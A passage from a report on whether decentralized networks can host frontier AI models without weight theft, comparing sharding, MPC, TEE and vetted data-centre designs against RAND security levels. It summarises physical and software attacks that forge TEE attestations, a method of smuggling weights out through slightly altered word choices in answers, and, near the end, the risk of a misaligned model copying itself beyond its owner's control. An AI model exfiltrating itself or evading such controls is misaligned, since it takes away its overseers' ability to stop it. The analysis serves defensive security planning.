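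Lee and colleagues describe this method as keeping weights private when the model runs on its owner's hardware. A company could prove to its customers that it had used the promised model without revealing its weights. But if the company ran the model on a machine rented from a stranger, the stranger would have the weights. Lee and colleagues add that the node needs the user's data in plain text.

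These proofs were also slow. In 2024, Lee and colleagues cited zkLLM, a system that took 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take at least 25 hours. *VeriLLM* reserves such proofs for disputes, where a single honest verifier could use one to show that a result was wrong.

### Claims and designs compared

The table assumes that the MPC parties don't collude and that the TEEs work as intended.

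| Project | Claim | Protection | What a node's operator sees | Model weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual with Nillion | Hides inputs and weights | MPC | Shares | Intended for secret models | Planned in an undated announcement |
| Nillion's nilAI | Hides prompts from the cloud provider | TEE | Encrypted data | Public | Live |
| COCOON | Only the client knows requests and responses | TEE | Statistics, logs and the choice of model | Public | Live; version for users' devices in development |
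| Chutes, standard mode | Encrypted communication, verified code and models | Software checks | Prompts, answers and all the weights | Public | Described for all models; 8 of 18 listed without a TEE in November 2026 |
| Chutes, TEE mode | Machine's owner can't view data | TEE | Encrypted memory | Public | Live for 10 of 18 models in November 2026 |
| Parallax | Lets people build their own AI cluster | Sharding | Its layers and their activations | Public models in tests | Released |
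| VeriLLM | Correct results for about 1% extra cost | Sharding and recomputation | Its layers and their activations; the full text at the first stage | Public model in tests | Tested prototype |
| Shard | No node holds the whole model | Sharding | Its layers and their activations | Public | Demonstrated on seven graphics cards |
| Mesh LLM | Pools spare computing power | Sharding | Its part of the model; the full text when one node handles the request | Public | Available |

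The most common gap is between protecting prompts and protecting the model. A TEE can in principle do both, but hiding the weights takes extra steps. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the model owner must encrypt the weights and release the key only after verifying the TEE. COCOON's workers instead load public models and check their hashes, which proves that a node has the right weights but doesn't hide them.

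Projects often call data "encrypted" when it is encrypted only in storage or in transit. Chutes' standard mode encrypts a program's main source file on disk to protect its owner's intellectual property, but the miner can still read the program's memory while it runs. Nillion describes the HTTPS connection to its service as "end-to-end protection", which is true only if decryption happens inside the TEE. If an ordinary server decrypted the traffic first, that server's operator could read the prompt.

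A project may also not have implemented the decentralized part of its design yet. COCOON's team plans to let anyone run a proxy and to hand control of its list of approved software to a decentralized organization, but for now the team runs the proxies and controls the list itself.

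## Could such a network safely host a company's most advanced model?

No available method lets an open network safely host a company's most advanced model. Plain sharding puts usable weights on strangers' machines, and changing the shards over time doesn't stop an attacker who can rent enough nodes. MPC is far too slow. TEEs would be the best option, but people with physical access to a server can defeat them cheaply. A closed group of vetted data centres could host the model much more safely, though it would resemble ordinary cloud hosting.

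### What the owner needs

The owner of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) needs to prevent theft of the weights, control who can run the model, and be able to shut it down. The model also has to run fast enough for customers. Theft is the most serious problem because the owner permanently loses control of the model.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop. The table gives a few of the measures RAND lists. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

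| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stays on the company's own devices, networks and cloud accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No outside service has access to the weights; at most 20 people can copy them |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; TEEs that withstand physical attack |
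| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, except for weights in production use |

RAND doesn't prescribe a level for any particular model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks that, according to RAND, match a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements.

Plain sharding on an open network does not meet even SL1. With 20 stages and ten replicas of each, up to 200 strangers would each have unrestricted access to part of the real weights.

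Companies don't meet the highest security levels (SLs) themselves. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted more detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with input from security staff at several AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. They require the weights to stay on a network with no outside connections, so no service that customers can reach could meet this standard, whoever ran it. SL3 and SL4 are therefore fairer tests for a decentralized network.

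### What a well-funded attacker could do

An attacker with money doesn't have to collect shards one at a time. Suppose the 20-stage network draws its nodes at random from a pool of 1,000, and the attacker controls 300 of them. The chance of holding every stage at the same moment is

(1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ = 56%

At $2 an hour for each machine, 300 machines cost $14,400 a day. Pluralis's method of changing the shards wouldn't help, because shards copied at the same moment fit together. Long and colleagues acknowledge that security weakens if many participants are dishonest, and a network hosting a valuable model can't rule that out unless it checks who its operators are.

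MPC would be too slow for customers, as described earlier, and an attacker could steal the model from a system like PUMA by hacking two of the three servers or bribing their operators. A model owner who ran one of the servers could stop the service by switching it off, but the other two operators could still rebuild the model.

### How a TEE gets the key to its shard

A TEE avoids most of MPC's delay because it decrypts the weights inside protected hardware and computes on them in the ordinary way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could run its model on other people's hardware without showing them the weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. Applied to one shard, the design works like this:

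1. The model's owner encrypts the shard and gives the encrypted file to the node.
2. The node starts an approved program in its TEE. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it, together with a temporary public key that the TEE has just created. This signed report is the attestation.
3. The owner's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
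4. If both are correct, the service encrypts the shard's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the node. Only the TEE can read it.
5. The TEE decrypts the shard and starts work.

The graphics cards need attestation and encrypted links too, as in Chutes' TEE mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that also encrypts the links between several cards in one machine. Nodes in different buildings would need separate encryption for the activations they send each other.

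This design gives the owner some control over who runs the model. The key service can record every request, stay offline when nobody needs a key, and refuse keys to old versions of the program with known flaws. It can't take back a key it has already released. The owner could stop a running model only if the approved program were built to erase the weights when the service stopped renewing permission.

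RAND's requirements for SL4 complicate this, because the TEE must create the encryption key and never release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service would therefore also have to run inside the TEE. In an open network, the service would then run on hardware owned by the node operator, who might steal the model.

Operators can also keep the encrypted shards, which an open network would send them as part of its normal operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might store encrypted weights until someone steals the key or finds a way to break the encryption.

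### Why physical possession is the hard case

If an attacker can forge an attestation, the key service will send the key to an unprotected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list forged attestations and physical attacks among the risks that come with the hardware, so a developer can't remove them by writing better software.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack of this kind that became public in October 2025. They put a home-made circuit board between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover the secret key behind an Intel machine's attestations. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate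 of about $170,000 for such a set-up.

With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any program. They also presented a graphics card's attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running the work with no TEE protection. One of the systems they broke was dstack, software from the TEE provider Phala.

Splitting the model would do little to stop this attack. An attacker with one stolen signing key could pose as a node for every stage and ask the key service for each shard in turn. The service could limit each processor to one shard, but the attacker could then use the same equipment to compromise several machines.

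Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. KU Leuven reported the Battering RAM attack, which used a device costing less than 50 euros and needed only limited access to a server's motherboard. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small device that makes some of a server's memory updates disappear, so the processor keeps using old data. The device takes minutes to install, and the researchers used it to forge attestations on Intel machines.

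Owners of current machines can't expect a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it couldn't correct the memory encryption with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but in an open network the person the TEE is supposed to keep out may have the server at home, with unlimited time to attack it unobserved.

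Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's TEE that can read protected memory and forge attestations, and *SKYFALL* describes another that extracts data from protected virtual machines. Both attacks require control of the software around the TEE, which an operator normally has. Manufacturers can often block software attacks with updates, but a network has to make sure every node installs them.

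Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The team showed that an attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

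Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding location checks or lists of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes having an organisation vouch for the machines. These measures should help, but they rely on whoever guards the building that houses the machines, and a stranger with a computer at home could no longer join the network.

Some new designs do not address this problem. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect customers' prompts, so it does not consider physical attacks and lets the cloud provider hold the weights.

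### Limiting what leaves the building

A data centre can also defend against theft by limiting its outgoing data. Weights are much larger than answers, so a limit that lets answers through can still make stealing the weights very slow. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that lets out no more than, say, 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a thief who controlled the servers but could only use the network would need 20 years to send out the full model.

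Such a limit allows customers little output. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, 5% is about 7 gigabytes a year. At four bytes of text per token, that allows 56 tokens per second across all customers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits, which some thought would severely harm legitimate use.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, let more data out but check it for hidden messages. They consider an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers by slightly changing the choice of words. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model and seed can work out which token should come next. Rounding differences sometimes change an honest server's choice,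 so the check estimates how likely each token is to be genuine.

On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check limited an attacker to hiding data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The company would have more time to notice, and the model might be out of date before the thief had all of it.

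The method works only if all outgoing data passes through a checkpoint that the company controls. In a decentralized network, the company has no such checkpoint, because independent operators own both the machines and their internet connections. If a shard isn't in a TEE, or if its operator has broken the TEE, the operator can copy the shard to a disk while every answer still passes the check.

Splitting a model between data centres also makes these limits harder to use, because each site has to send out activations. A stage of Llama 3 sends 16 kilobytes of activations per token, about 4,000 times the size of the text. Under the same 7-gigabyte limit, it could process less than one token a minute.

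The company could recompute the activations to check them, but an attacker could hide data in the normal rounding differences. If the attacker could change one bit in each of the 8,192 numbers undetected, every token would carry a kilobyte of stolen weights. At 100 tokens per second, the attacker could steal a 17-gigabyte stage in about two days.

### A closed network of vetted data centres

The company could instead choose five data-centre operators, inspect their buildings, check their staff and release keys only to processors on an approved list. An attacker could then no longer join under many names, and guards would make it much harder to attach a device to a server. The company could also monitor outgoing data and sue an operator who breaks the contract.

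This arrangement could plausibly reach SL3, provided the TEEs prevent the operators from accessing the weights. SL4 would be much harder. It requires TEEs that withstand physical attack, according to RAND, and current ones don't, so a bribed technician with a few minutes alone at a server would still be a danger. RAND also doubts that standard cloud services are isolated enough.

The company would also have little reason to split the model between sites, since each data centre could hold all of it. Splitting it would limit a corrupt employee at one site to stealing some of the layers, but the sites would have to exchange activations over long-distance links. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between the facilities that hold weights, which rules out a pipeline between them.

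The closed network would lose much of the original openness. Volunteers couldn't take part, nobody could join anonymously, and the model's owner would choose the members. Several companies would still own the hardware, possibly in different countries, and customers could still connect from anywhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run AI models for customers on their cloud platforms, so the closed network would mostly be a stricter version of an existing service.

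### Shared cost, resilience and the off switch

A more open system would have real advantages. Long and colleagues argue that a large group could pool its computers to train and run a model that none of its members could afford alone. The service could survive the loss of some operators, and no single company could cut users off or change the terms. These arguments are strongest for a model that many people build together, and weaker for a company that can already pay for data centres and wants to keep control.

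Resilience also makes a model hard to stop. Long and colleagues warn that their method for changing shards prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights. It could block safety evaluations and help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation. To reduce the danger, they suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements.

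Outsiders could still test such a model by sending it prompts. But researchers who need the complete weights, for example to look for hidden behaviour, couldn't get them. Monitoring also wouldn't stop a dangerous model if the operators earning money from it refused to switch it off.

A network could give someone an off switch, such as control of the key service or of the model's first and last stages. Whoever had it could also cut off users, which decentralization is partly meant to prevent. The switch also wouldn't stop copies that operators had already made. Thiergart and colleagues add that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of its owner's control. Such a model would be especially hard to stop on a network designed to keep running when nodes disappear.

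The table compares the designs for a frontier model.

| Design | Theft by a well-funded group | Control over who runs it | Ability to stop it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sharding, open network | Easy | Lost once someone has every stage | Owner can stop the service if it runs one end of the model, but not the copies | Usable |
| Shards changed over time, open network | Possible with enough nodes, and probably with a customer account | Better until someone assembles a matching set | Same; weights also harder to inspect | Slightly slower than plain sharding |
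| MPC among operators | Requires enough operators to collude | Good below that number | Good if the owner runs a necessary server | Far too slow |
| Shards in TEEs, open network | Possible with cheap equipment and physical access | Good until someone forges an attestation | Good if nodes need regular permission and the TEE holds | Usable |
| Vetted data centres with TEEs | Much harder, but insiders remain a risk | Good | Good | Close to ordinary cloud hosting |

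### What would change the answer

Better hardware would do the most to make such a network safe. Processors and graphics cards would need to detect tampering and erase their secrets, and their memory encryption would have to hide repeated data and reject old data. An older version of Intel's TEE varied its encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and a ten-layer stage of Llama 3 needs 17 gigabytes. Thiergart and colleagues expect new security features in AI chips to take years to develop. Independent researchers with physical access to the hardware would then have to try to break those features.

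A large improvement in MPC could also change the answer. Even under the most optimistic projection for a 70-billion-weight model, MPC would have to become 1,200 times as fast to produce ten tokens per second. The operators would still have to be so independent that no attacker could control enough of them to break its security.

A less valuable model would need less protection. A company might accept the risk for a model that is well behind the frontier and has no dangerous abilities, especially if it plans to publish the weights in a few months anyway.
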